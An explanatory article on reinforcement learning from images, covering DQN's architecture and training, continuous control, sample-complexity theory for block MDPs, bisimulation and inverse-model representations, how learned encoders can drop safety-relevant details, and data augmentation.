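# Reinforcement learning from images and the safety of the policies it produces

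## From camera images to actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In reinforcement learning from images, or visual reinforcement learning, the agent gets its information about the world as pictures, such as the screen of a video game or the feed from a camera on a robot arm or a car. After each action, the agent receives the next picture and a reward, which is a number that scores how things went, but it is not told the correct action. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with good results become more likely.

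Modern reinforcement learning from images dates from 2013, when the London company DeepMind trained a neural network (a long chain of multiplications and additions with adjustable weights) to play seven Atari 2600 games from the pixels on the screen. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave the network no description of the games or list of things to look for, such as balls or paddles (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). The network beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. Researchers now apply later versions of the method to robot control, where a bad action can break something or hurt someone.

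### Reward, value and policy

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. In the Atari experiments, the reward was the change in the game's score. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on an observation. Here it is a neural network, and learning means changing its weights.

An agent that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would play most games badly, because a good move may pay off only much later, in Atari sometimes thousands of steps later. So the agent aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

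G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent used 0.99. At that setting, a point scored 100 decisions from now counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of a point scored now. Those 100 decisions cover less than seven seconds of play, since the console draws 60 frames a second and the agent decides once every four frames. A point scored a minute from now counts for roughly a ten-thousandth of a point scored now.

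A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a situation. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the two usual forms. V(s) is the expected return from state s onward if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the Q values are accurate, the agent only has to choose the available action with the largest value.

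Designers can express what they want only through the reward, and they often distort it for convenience. Mnih and colleagues turned every gain in score into +1 and every loss into −1, so that one set of training parameters would suit games with very different scoring. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. The agent may score lower in an arcade game as a result, but the same change would be disastrous for a car whose reward penalizes both late arrival and collision, because the two would count as equally bad.

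### State and observation

The state is the full set of facts that determine what happens next. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes the state of an Atari game as the 128 bytes of the console's working memory. The agent receives only the screen image, which can omit part of the state.

In Pong, the table-tennis video game, a single screen shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A ball travelling left and a ball travelling right through the same spot produce the same picture, yet they require different paddle movements. A policy that receives only that picture cannot tell the two situations apart, however long it trains. A task in which the agent's observations leave out part of the state is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a plain Markov decision process (MDP), the agent receives the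 state itself.

The usual remedy is frame stacking, in which the agent receives the last few frames together as one observation, so that the ball's movement between frames shows its direction and speed. The Atari agents used four frames. Hausknecht and Stone checked 49 Atari games and found none in which four frames left the state ambiguous. They add that the state would remain ambiguous in a card game such as Blackjack, because the dealer's cards never appear on the screen.

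If a policy's input is four images, taken from every fourth frame of video at 60 frames a second, it covers about a fifth of a second. That is enough for playing Pong but very little for driving on a street. A child who walked behind a parked van one second ago is still part of the environment's state but doesn't appear in any of the four images.

An alternative to stacking frames is to give the network memory. Hausknecht and Stone gave the network one frame at a time and replaced one of its layers with a recurrent layer, which carries a running summary forward from step to step. The recurrent network learned to play Pong well even when they blanked each screen with probability one half. On nine ordinary games, it did about as well on average as the frame-stacking network. When they trained both networks on normal screens and tested them on randomly blanked ones, both lost a good part of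 their score, but the recurrent network lost less. Frame stacking is still common. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, feeds its agent the last three color frames.

### Why a table fails

The oldest form of reinforcement learning stores Q values, learned from experience, in a table with one row for each situation and one column for each action. For images, this table would be impossibly large. A grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels holds 7,056 values, and a stack of four holds 28,224. If each value can take 256 levels of brightness, there are 256^28,224 possible inputs, or about 10^67,970.

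Nearly all of those inputs are visual noise that no game would display. The console's 128 bytes of memory allow at most about 10^308 states, and Hausknecht and Stone estimate that a typical game has millions. But even a table restricted to pictures that do occur would fail, because what the agent learns in one row doesn't carry over to any other. If one pixel changes brightness, the agent is on a new, empty row, even if it has already seen a thousand almost identical pictures.

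A network avoids this because all inputs share the same weights, so a correction made after one picture also shifts the value estimates for many others. This lets the network cope with new pictures. It is also a source of danger, because corrections spread to whatever pictures the network treats as similar, and nobody has specified what similar means. The encoder, the part of the network that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, determines which pictures are treated as similar.

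### One image through the 2015 Atari network

The 2015 version of DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) is now a historical system, but it is still the easiest to follow from end to end. *Averaged-DQN* (2016), a follow-up that used the same setup, lists its dimensions.

The console draws 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colors. A preprocessing step removes the color and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84, which loses information, since two objects that differ only in hue can become the same grey. Four of these pictures form the input.

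Three convolutional layers come next. A convolutional layer consists of filters, each a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At every stop, the filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and the layer replaces negative sums with zero. Each filter thus produces a map of where a pattern occurs in the image. An 8-pixel-wide filter that moves 4 pixels at a time across 84 pixels makes (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 stops in each direction, so the first layer's 32 filters turn each picture stack into 32 maps of 20 by 20. The same formula gives the map sizes for the other two layers.

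| Stage | Operation | Output | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | four grey pictures | 84 × 84 × 4 | 28,224 |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, in steps of 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 12,800 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, in steps of 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 5,184 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, in steps of 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 3,136 |
| Dense layer | each unit combines all 3,136 numbers | 512 | 512 |
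| Output | one Q value per action | 4 to 18 | 4 to 18 |

The convolutional layers are DQN's encoder, and the 3,136 numbers they produce are its latent vector, also called the representation of the image. The dense layer, which holds most of the network's weights, combines those numbers, and the output layer gives one Q value for each joystick action. A single pass through the network therefore scores every action, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

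Hausknecht and Stone searched for the inputs that most strongly activated individual filters in a similar network trained on flickering Pong. Most first-layer filters detected only the paddle. Some second-layer filters responded to a ball moving in a particular direction, and nearly all third-layer filters responded to the ball and paddle together. The network learned these detectors without a programmer specifying them. DQN's training objective has no term for describing the scene faithfully, and the encoder's weights change only in ways that should improve the network's value estimates. The encoder may therefore drop a detail that never helped to predict reward, even if a person would think it important.

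Kim and colleagues write that visual reinforcement learning has largely relied on shallow convolutional networks like DQN's for more than a decade, while most of the innovation has been in training algorithms.

### How the network learns

DQN begins with random weights, so its first value estimates are meaningless. It corrects them with Q-learning, a method that compares each estimate with a slightly better-informed one made a step later. Suppose the agent took action a on observation s, received reward r, and then received observation s′. The target for Q(s, a) is

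y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. The target is better informed than the old estimate because it contains one real reward. The rest of it is still the network's own guess.

Here is one update with invented numbers. In Pong, the agent moves its paddle up and wins a point, so r = 1. Before the move, the network's estimate for "up" was 0.80. For the next observation, its estimates for up, down and stay are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The target uses the largest of these, so it is 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 1.495, and the error is 1.495 − 0.80 = 0.695. A table with a learning rate of 0.1 would move its entry a tenth of the way to the target, to 0.8695. DQN has no table, so it calculates how each weight in the network contributed to the squared error and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. If the game had ended on that point, there would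 be no next observation and the target would be 1.

A network that learns from its own guesses can go badly wrong, because a change to its weights also changes its targets. DQN has two safeguards against this. The first is a second copy of the network that computes the targets. The algorithm updates this copy only every 10,000 steps, so the targets stay fixed in between. The second is experience replay, which stores past steps in a large memory and trains the network on random samples from it. Mnih and colleagues illustrate the need for replay with an agent whose best action is currently "left". Its newest data will come mostly from the left side of the screen, and training on that data alone can set up a feedback loop. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched replay off.

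The agent also has to try actions that look bad, or it would never discover that some of them are good. The 2013 agent began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to one in ten over the first million frames. Random actions are harmless in an emulator but can cause damage on real machines, which is one reason why learning on them is hard.

According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games, using the same network layout and settings for every game. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall. Although the same method worked for many games, a network trained on one game could not play another well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

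### Steering wheels and other continuous controls

DQN's network has one output per action, which works for a joystick with a handful of positions but not for a steering wheel, which can take any angle within a range. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) explains why dividing the range into a few settings does not help much. An arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and finer control increases the number rapidly. The paper's method, DDPG, is an actor-critic method, meaning it trains two networks. The actor takes the observation and outputs the action itself, such as a steering angle of 4.2 degrees. The critic takes the observation and that action and outputs one Q value. The critic learns from the same kind of target as DQN, but with the actor's choice at the next step in place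 of the maximum. To improve the actor, the algorithm computes how the critic's output would change with a slightly different angle. If 4.3 degrees would score higher than 4.2, it adjusts the actor's weights to increase the angle slightly.

Lillicrap and colleagues tried this on a racing game with steering, acceleration and braking. Some training runs from pixels produced a policy that could complete a lap, while others with the same code and settings never learned to drive sensibly. Results also split this way when the agent received exact measurements instead of images, so the images cannot fully explain the failures. They also found that the critic's estimates matched the returns the agent went on to collect on simple tasks but not on harder ones, though the policies often performed well anyway. A high value estimate is therefore weak evidence that an action is good, let alone safe.

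DQN and DDPG are model-free, meaning they learn values and actions directly from experience, without learning to predict what the environment will do. A model-based agent learns to make these predictions and uses them to plan. According to Echchahed and Castro, model-based methods need less experience but are more complex. With images, the predictions usually come from a world model, a network that forecasts the next latent vector.

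### How an image-based policy can be unsafe

The simplest failure is that the policy misreads the scene. Its encoder learned from whatever images were in the training data. Echchahed and Castro write that in complex environments, agents trained directly from pixels generalize worse, even when the changes are minor. A robot that reliably picks up cups under laboratory lights may miss them at dusk.

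A policy can also interpret the scene correctly and pursue the wrong goal. Good training results show that the agent collected reward in the training situations, but more than one goal may be consistent with those results. If the exit is always beside a green lamp during training, an agent that heads for the lamp earns as much reward as one that heads for the exit, but it fails when the lamp is moved elsewhere. Sometimes the reward itself is flawed. Mnih and colleagues mention that earlier Atari-playing agents produced by an evolutionary algorithm exploited design flaws in several games.

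An attacker might also try to make the policy fail by putting a sticker on a road sign or tampering with pixel values between the camera and the network.

Finally, a policy may break a limit that its reward does not include. If a robot is rewarded only for fast delivery, training does not teach it to keep its distance from people, and may well favor a shorter path that passes close to them.

Researchers test whether a trained agent misreads images by changing the appearance of the scene around it. To check whether it learned the wrong goal, they separate the intended goal from whatever accompanied it in training. They test its vulnerability to attack by deliberately altering the images. To address unstated limits, they add explicit constraints or a separate safeguard and count the violations that remain. They use proofs, training experiments and inspection of the networks to study why these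 failures arise, and trials on physical robots to check whether the results hold outside a simulator.

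## What proofs say about learning from images

A proof about reinforcement learning shows how much experience an algorithm needs under certain assumptions about the environment. The usual result is that the algorithm is "probably approximately correct", which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) defines to mean that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy comes within ε of the best possible expected return after N episodes, or complete attempts at the task. Such a guarantee is useless for learning from images if N grows with the number of possible images.

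### The cost of dimension

The obvious way to fix a Q table with one row per picture is to make each row cover many similar pictures. Suppose d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each situation, and values barely change over a distance of 0.1. Cutting every axis into ten intervals gives a grid of 10^d cells, and the table needs one row per cell. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Four numbers describe a cart balancing a pole (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and turning speed), so the grid has 10,000 cells. DQN receives 28,224 brightness values, so its grid would have 10^28,224 cells.

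Compression alone doesn't lift the curse. DQN's latent vector has 3,136 numbers, and a grid over those would still have 10^3,136 cells.

Learning is easier because a few underlying numbers generate the pictures. A camera image of the cart has thousands of pixels, but the positions and speeds of the cart and pole determine nearly everything in it that matters for balancing. An algorithm that recovered these four numbers from the pixels would need only as much data as a problem with d = 4. For a table with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Steier gives the best possible rate as S·A·H³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a practical number of episodes only if S counts the underlying situations rather than the pictures.

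### Block MDPs

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) formalized this hope as the block MDP in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. In a block MDP, the environment has a finite number of hidden states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each hidden state produces images at random from its own collection, or block, and no image belongs to two blocks. A perfect decoder therefore exists, meaning a function that maps each image to the hidden state that produced it. The agent has to learn this function.

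For a warehouse robot that can stand at 50 marked spots, photographs taken from spot 12 at noon and at dusk belong to the same block. If two aisles look identical to the camera, the warehouse is not a block MDP, because the same image could come from more than one spot. Pong is not a block MDP either when each observation is a single frame, but stacking four frames fixes this.

Learning the decoder is difficult because the images have no labels. The algorithm of Du and colleagues creates labels one time step at a time, moving forward. At each step, it trains a regression to predict from each new image which previous hidden state and action led to it. Images from the same hidden state get the same prediction, so the algorithm can group them and use the groups as labels for the next step. For example, if "up" always leads to room C and "down" always leads to room D, images of the two rooms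 get predictions with no overlap.

The method fails when two hidden states follow from the same earlier states and actions in the same proportions. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road with probability one half, whatever the car does. The regression then gives the same prediction for the road with the pedestrian and the road without one, so the algorithm groups them together. This does not harm exploration, since any policy reaches both equally often, but a driver needs to distinguish them. Du and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption. They also assume realizability, meaning that the set of functions the algorithm searches contains a correct one.

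Under these assumptions, the number of episodes needed depends on the number of hidden states, actions, steps and candidate decoders, but not directly on the number of possible images. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) lists the rates of several algorithms for finding a near-optimal policy, including its own, MusIK. Here |Φ| is the number of candidate decoders, and η is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest-to-reach hidden state.

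| Algorithm | Episodes needed, up to constants and logarithms | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | A²H³S³·log\|Φ\| / ε² | no efficient way to compute it |
| HOMER | AHS⁶(S²A³ + log\|Φ\|) / min(ε², η³) | no guarantee if η is zero |
| BRIEE | A¹⁴H⁹S⁸·log\|Φ\| / ε⁴ | halving ε costs 16 times the data |
| MusIK | A²H⁴S¹⁰(AS³ + log\|Φ\|) / ε² | high powers of S |

The bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of possible weight settings, which keeps that term manageable for neural networks. DQN's convolutional layers have about 78,000 weights, and at 32 bits each, the natural logarithm of the number of settings is only about 1.7 million. Even so, for a toy world with 10 hidden states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the worst-case bounds are about 3 × 10¹³ episodes for OLIVE and 3 × 10²¹ for MusIK, before division by ε². In a validation experiment, MusIK matched or beat earlier algorithms with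 guarantees, and obviously used far fewer episodes than that. The theorems establish that image size doesn't enter the bounds, but the bounds are no use for estimating how many episodes training will take.

An algorithm that needs few samples may still need an infeasible amount of computation. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) studied which prediction problems an algorithm must be able to solve in order to explore a block MDP. Predicting a number from one image, as in value estimation, is not enough in general. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) constructs block MDPs in which no algorithm can use a solver for that problem to do reinforcement learning without exponential computation. Rohatgi and Foster prove that, under a mild condition, predicting a number from a pair of images is both necessary and sufficient. If the agent can return at will to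 any situation it has seen, single-image prediction is enough. Training that reveals the hidden states also makes the problem easier, according to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), because the decoder can then learn from labelled images. A simulator can let the agent return to earlier situations and can reveal the hidden states, but a physical robot can rarely jump back to an earlier moment, and its true state is often unavailable.

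### Good features can be nearly useless

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), a different team with the same first author, proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that learning can take exponentially many episodes even when the agent is given an excellent encoder. In their setting, a weighted sum of the encoder's features approximates the Q values of every policy with an error of at most δ, and the agent lacks only the weights.

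One example is a binary tree. The agent starts at the top and goes left or right at each level until it reaches the bottom. With 30 levels, the tree has 2²⁹ = 536,870,912 end states. One of them gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. After a million attempts, the agent has about a 0.2% chance of having found that state.

If every state in the tree has a feature vector that points in a random direction, the vectors will be almost perpendicular in high dimensions. With 3,136 numbers per vector, as in DQN, a standard probability bound shows that every pair of the roughly one billion vectors in this tree will almost certainly overlap by less than 0.2, where 1 means identical. If the rewarded state's vector is used as the weights, the weighted sum is 1 for that state and between −0.2 and 0.2 for every other end state. The same method works at each level above, because only one state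 there leads to the reward. So there are weights that give the values to within 0.2. But the random features contain no information about which state is rewarded, so the agent must still search half a billion end states.

Du and colleagues show that the search takes this long even if the agent knows the whole layout of the tree. The problem becomes this hard once the error is on the order of √(H/d), where d is the number of features. They also prove an exponential lower bound for the case where a linear rule on the features reproduces the optimal policy exactly, with a clear margin between the right and wrong actions.

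This problem doesn't arise in ordinary supervised learning, where someone supplies the examples. A few expert demonstrations would lead the agent straight to the rewarding state. Without them, the agent has to collect its own data, and until it has the weights it can't tell which states to explore. Most tasks give more hints than this tree does, but a task that gives a reward only after a long correct sequence of actions is close to it.

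### What has to change for learning to be possible

Positive results avoid the tree's difficulty by making stronger assumptions. If a weighted sum of the features gives the optimal Q values exactly, and actions have deterministic results, a polynomial number of episodes is enough. Some results instead assume good coverage, meaning that the agent's starting points or its data already include the places a good policy visits. Others assume a block MDP, in which the amount there is to discover is limited by the number of hidden states, which is a billion for the tree.

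A linear MDP places its assumption on the environment's dynamics. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of each next state as an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′), and r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

Substituting this into the definition of the Q value gives

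Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = φ(s, a) · [θ + γ Σ μ(s′) V(s′)]

where the sums run over all next states s′. The bracket doesn't depend on s or a, so the Q values of every policy are exactly linear in the features φ. With d features, Steier gives a rate of d³H⁴/ε² episodes.

Such a factorization always exists if φ may be infinitely long, so the assumption is that a short φ is enough. Small errors are tolerable here if their sum over all next states is small. The tree's features are far from meeting this condition, because although each probability is off by at most 0.2, there are hundreds of millions of them.

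Gao and colleagues learn approximate factors, called spectral representations, from recorded transitions. On more than 20 simulated control tasks, including some from images, these methods performed comparably to or better than leading alternatives. But the theorem doesn't automatically transfer to such learned features. Steier warns that applying linear-MDP bounds to arbitrary deep-network features can produce "misleading confidence". He suggests fitting value functions on data from a random policy and checking whether the errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. If they do, the features are inadequate.

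### Measuring similarity by consequences

Block MDPs treat two images as either the same or different. A bisimulation metric gives a distance instead, and it measures differences in what happens next, not in pixels. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use this definition:

d(x, y) = max over actions of [(1 − c)·|r(x) − r(y)| + c·W(next from x, next from y)]

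Here r(x) and r(y) are the rewards for the action, c is a weight between 0 and 1, and W is the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance. If the two sets of possible next situations are thought of as piles of sand, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving one unit of sand from x′ to y′ takes d(x′, y′) units of work. The distance d is defined in terms of itself, but it can be computed by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they settle.

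The metric is useful because it limits how far values can differ. Set c equal to the discount factor γ. Suppose that, looking n steps ahead, the optimal values of any two situations differ by at most d/(1 − γ). This is true for n = 0, where all values are zero. One step further ahead, the values of x and y differ by at most the reward difference plus γ times the difference in expected next values. By the supposition, the latter is at most W/(1 − γ). For each action, the total is therefore at most

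|r(x) − r(y)| + γW/(1 − γ) = [(1 − γ)·|r(x) − r(y)| + γW] / (1 − γ) ≤ d(x, y)/(1 − γ)

So the limit holds at every n, and hence for the optimal value function: |V*(x) − V*(y)| ≤ d(x, y)/(1 − γ).

Two images might show a robot arm in the same pose, one in front of a blank wall and the other in front of a television. The background affects neither the reward nor the arm, and the arm doesn't affect the background. All distances start at zero. In the first round, each action earns the same reward in both images, so their distance stays zero. In the next round, the arm's possible next poses are equally likely in both cases, so the sand only has to move between images with matching poses, which are at distance zero. The distance between the original two images therefore stays zero in this and every later round, even if the television changes most of the pixels.

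When γ = 0.9, an arm that holds its target and earns 1 at every step has a value of 10. An arm that will reach the target in one step, and earns 0 until then, has a value of 9. The distance between them is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so the bound allows a value difference of 0.1/0.1 = 1, which equals the actual difference. A third arm, jammed forever at zero reward, has a value of 0 and is at distance 1 from the first, so the bound allows a difference of 1/0.1 = 10, which again equals the actual difference.

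### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang and colleagues built a training method on this idea, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It draws stored experiences, pairs them at random and adjusts the encoder so that the distance between two latent vectors matches the difference in consequences. For latent vectors z₁ and z₂ with rewards r₁ and r₂, the loss is

( ‖z₁ − z₂‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ·W₂(predicted next from z₁, predicted next from z₂) )²

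where ‖z₁ − z₂‖ adds up the absolute differences between the entries. A small dynamics network predicts the next latent vector as a bell curve. W₂ is a variant of the earth mover's distance with a simple formula for bell curves. The reward difference has weight 1 here, not 1 − c, which stretches all distances by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). A standard actor-critic algorithm learns the policy from the latent vectors. DBC also drops the maximum over actions and uses the actions the agent actually took. Two situations can therefore look alike merely because the current policy never tries the action that would tell them apart.

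In simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, a method that trains its latent vectors to reconstruct the image generally did best. When the researchers put natural videos behind the simulated body, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives. On a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles, agents trained with DBC drove 179 meters on average, compared with 123 for plain actor-critic learning and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and next latent vectors. But DBC's crash intensity was higher than DeepMDP's, at 2,673 compared with 1,958. Each method had only three training runs.

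The driving reward gives 1 per meter of progress and subtracts a ten-thousandth of each collision's impulse in newton-seconds. Stopping a one-tonne car dead from 36 km/h takes an impulse of 10,000 newton-seconds, so that crash subtracts 1, the same as losing one meter of progress or holding the wheel at full lock for a twentieth of a second. If the crash leaves the car stuck, it also loses the reward for any progress it could have made. Apart from that loss, a metric learned from this reward places crashing very close to not crashing.

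Later work casts doubt on how much the metric itself contributes. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five such methods with simpler ones in 370 task configurations with various distractors. Plain actor-critic learning and DeepMDP were strong competitors. Most of the metric methods also train the encoder to predict the next latent vector, and several predict the reward as well. When Luo and colleagues trained the encoder with the metric loss alone, it helped only marginally to filter out distractors. They also point out that the exact metric removes irrelevant noise perfectly, but the version tied to the current policy is proven to do so only if the policy already ignores the noise. The proof therefore doesn't cover a half-trained policy that reacts to the television. The idea is still in use. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation loss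 to a world model used for planning.

### Keeping only what the agent can influence

Inverse models determine what is relevant in an image without using reward. The network takes the current image and a later one and predicts the first action the agent took between them. Multi-step inverse models, which MusIK in the table above uses, allow a longer gap between the two images. A moving background is exogenous noise, which changes by itself and holds no information about the agent's actions, so encoding it doesn't improve the prediction.

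With a gap of one step, a model may drop a wall five steps ahead, because the wall doesn't change what one step forward looks like. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) criticizes the usual multi-step models for requiring a fixed gap, which can leave out information needed for control.

A more serious problem is that things the agent can't influence may still matter. A traffic light changes on a timer, whatever the car does. If the training data come from random actions, the light doesn't help predict those actions, and an inverse model can discard it. The exogenous block MDP, the formal model that justifies ignoring exogenous parts, assumes that they never affect the reward. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) instead lets the algorithm exploit the fact that some variables evolve independently of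 its actions, and proves that how hard learning is depends mainly on the size of this exogenous part.

The table shows what each approach would keep if it worked perfectly, for a car learning on an otherwise empty road.

| Visible in the image | Bisimulation metric | Inverse model, random actions | Spectral representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting clouds | discards | discards | keeps |
| Traffic light, reward penalizes running it | keeps | can discard | keeps |
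| Traffic light, reward ignores it | discards | can discard | keeps |
| The car's position in its lane, reward depends on it | keeps | keeps | keeps |

Spectral representations keep the most information because they describe how the whole scene evolves. When the number of features is limited, though, using some to describe the clouds leaves fewer for the traffic light.

### Two consequences for safety

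The robot described earlier earns its reward only for fast delivery. One image shows an empty corridor, and another shows a person standing close to the robot's path. If the robot can brush past the person without slowing down, every action earns the same reward in both cases and leads to the same later rewards. As with the television, the distance between the two images is therefore zero, and an encoder that matches the metric perfectly gives them the same latent vector. Successful training thus removes the person from the representation. Zhang and colleagues note a harmless version of this problem, in which a representation learned for walking won't work for picking up objects because it will ignore the objects.

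Including the danger in the reward restores the distinction, but the difference may be small. With c = 0.99, a one-time penalty of 1 for brushing past someone adds 0.01 to the distance, while two states whose rewards stay at 0 and 1 permanently are a distance of 1 apart. Errors of 0.02 in a learned metric can hide the effect of the penalty.

Aliasing means giving the same latent vector to situations that call for different actions. Suppose two situations share the latent vector z, and no action is safe in both. A policy that acts on z chooses each action with the same probability in both situations. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities of acting safely in the first and in the second. Because no action is safe in both, p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, so in at least one of the situations the policy acts unsafely at least half the time. More training of the later layers can't fix this, and neither can a safety filter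 that reads the same z. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, measured failures of this sort on a robot whose camera could not reliably reveal the temperature of a pan.

Average scores can hide the problem. If the dangerous situation makes up 1% of the encounters with z, a policy that always acts as if it were in the harmless situation is right 99% of the time but wrong in every dangerous case.

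Sometimes one action, such as stopping, is safe in both situations, and the policy can take it, though it will then stop when it doesn't need to. Otherwise the policy needs more information to tell the situations apart. Retraining the encoder can help if the images differ, but if they are identical, only memory or another sensor can provide that information.

Near-aliasing is almost as bad. If two latent vectors are 0.01 apart and the correct steering angles differ by 20 degrees, the policy must change its output at a rate of 2,000 degrees per unit of latent distance. At that rate, small amounts of camera noise would also cause large changes in steering.

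### What proofs can't show about a trained network

The guarantees depend on conditions that nobody can confirm for a real camera and a real network. Realizability requires that the candidates include a correct decoder, and the block structure requires that no two hidden states ever produce the same image. Many theorems assume a related condition, Bellman completeness, which means that the allowed value functions can also express the targets used to train them. Steier writes that this condition can rarely be checked in practice.

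Errors in the representation are even harder to pin down. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an encoder groups situations within a distance ε of each other, and its learned distances are off by at most L, then values computed from the groups are off by at most

(2ε + 2L) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

With γ = c = 0.99, the denominator is 0.0001. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so an L of 0.005 makes the bound as large as that whole range. L is also the worst error over all pairs of situations, so it can't be established from a finite sample of pairs.

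A guarantee about expected return does not rule out rare disasters. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy whose expected return is within 0.01 of the best may still fail completely in one episode out of a hundred. The proofs for learned decoders apply to images drawn from the same distribution as the training images. A decoder that is right on 99.9% of those images can still be wrong on every image taken in fog.

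## Training experiments on how the encoder learns

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated bodies that researchers use to compare learning methods. One of them, the cheetah, is a two-legged runner whose state consists of 17 numbers. An agent that learns from images instead receives three color pictures of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers, and must extract the state information it needs from them. The body, reward and physics are the same in both cases, but for years the agents with images learned far more slowly. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) called learning directly from pixels "prohibitively slow". Kim and colleagues write in 2026 that agents with images still need more data than agents that receive the state.

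Most experiments on this problem give the agent a small, fixed amount of experience. On Atari, the agent usually makes 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. On the Control Suite, it usually takes 100,000 or 500,000 steps, and the highest possible return per episode is 1,000.

### Why reward alone teaches an encoder little

An encoder like DQN's learns only from errors in the value estimates. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the agent's first 10,000 random actions never succeed, then every stored reward is 0 and every target is γ times the network's estimate for the next picture. A network that outputs 0 for every picture meets all of these targets exactly. Its error is zero, so training on these thousands of pictures doesn't change the encoder.

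Frequent rewards help, but early targets still consist mostly of the network's poor estimates. A large network can also fit a small set of targets by memorizing incidental details of the stored images. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* that the agent has to learn a representation as well as a policy, and standard reinforcement learning already needs a great deal of experience to learn the policy alone.

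The 2019 paper addressed this by also training the encoder to reconstruct the image, but that approach has its own weaknesses. The methods below use other training signals.

### Random shifts

Data augmentation makes extra training examples by altering existing ones. A random shift adds a border of, say, four pixels around an 84 by 84 picture, then cuts out a new 84 by 84 window at a random position. The window fits in 9 × 9 = 81 positions, so one stored picture yields 81 slightly different versions.

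*CURL* (2020) cuts 84 by 84 windows out of 100 by 100 frames, and it uses the same window position for every frame in a stack so that cropping doesn't change how objects appear to move. Suppose a ball is at column 40 in one frame and column 42 in the next. If both frames are shifted three pixels to the right, the ball appears at columns 43 and 45 and still travels two pixels to the right. If the first frame were shifted three pixels right and the second one pixel left, the ball would appear at columns 43 and 41 and seem to travel left.

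The loss is the usual squared value error, computed on shifted images:

( Q(shifted o, a) − y )², with y = r + γ · Q(shifted o′, a′)

o and o′ are the current and next observations, and a′ is the policy's action at o′. Because the network is trained on the same situation in many positions with nearly the same target, it can no longer fit that target by memorizing exact pixel values.

Averaging over shifts can also make the target steadier. Suppose r = 1 and γ = 0.99, and the critic values the next observation at 60 under one shift and 66 under another. The targets are 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4 and 1 + 0.99 × 66 = 66.34, which differ by 5.94 even though both pictures show the same moment. With one random shift per update, the target for this memory would jump between the two values. Averaging them gives 63.37, and if the current observation also enters in two shifted copies, training pulls both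 predictions toward that number. If the errors under different shifts were independent, averaging two targets would reduce their spread by about 30%. Averaging does not remove an error they share, so if the true value of the next observation is 40, the averaged target is still far too high.

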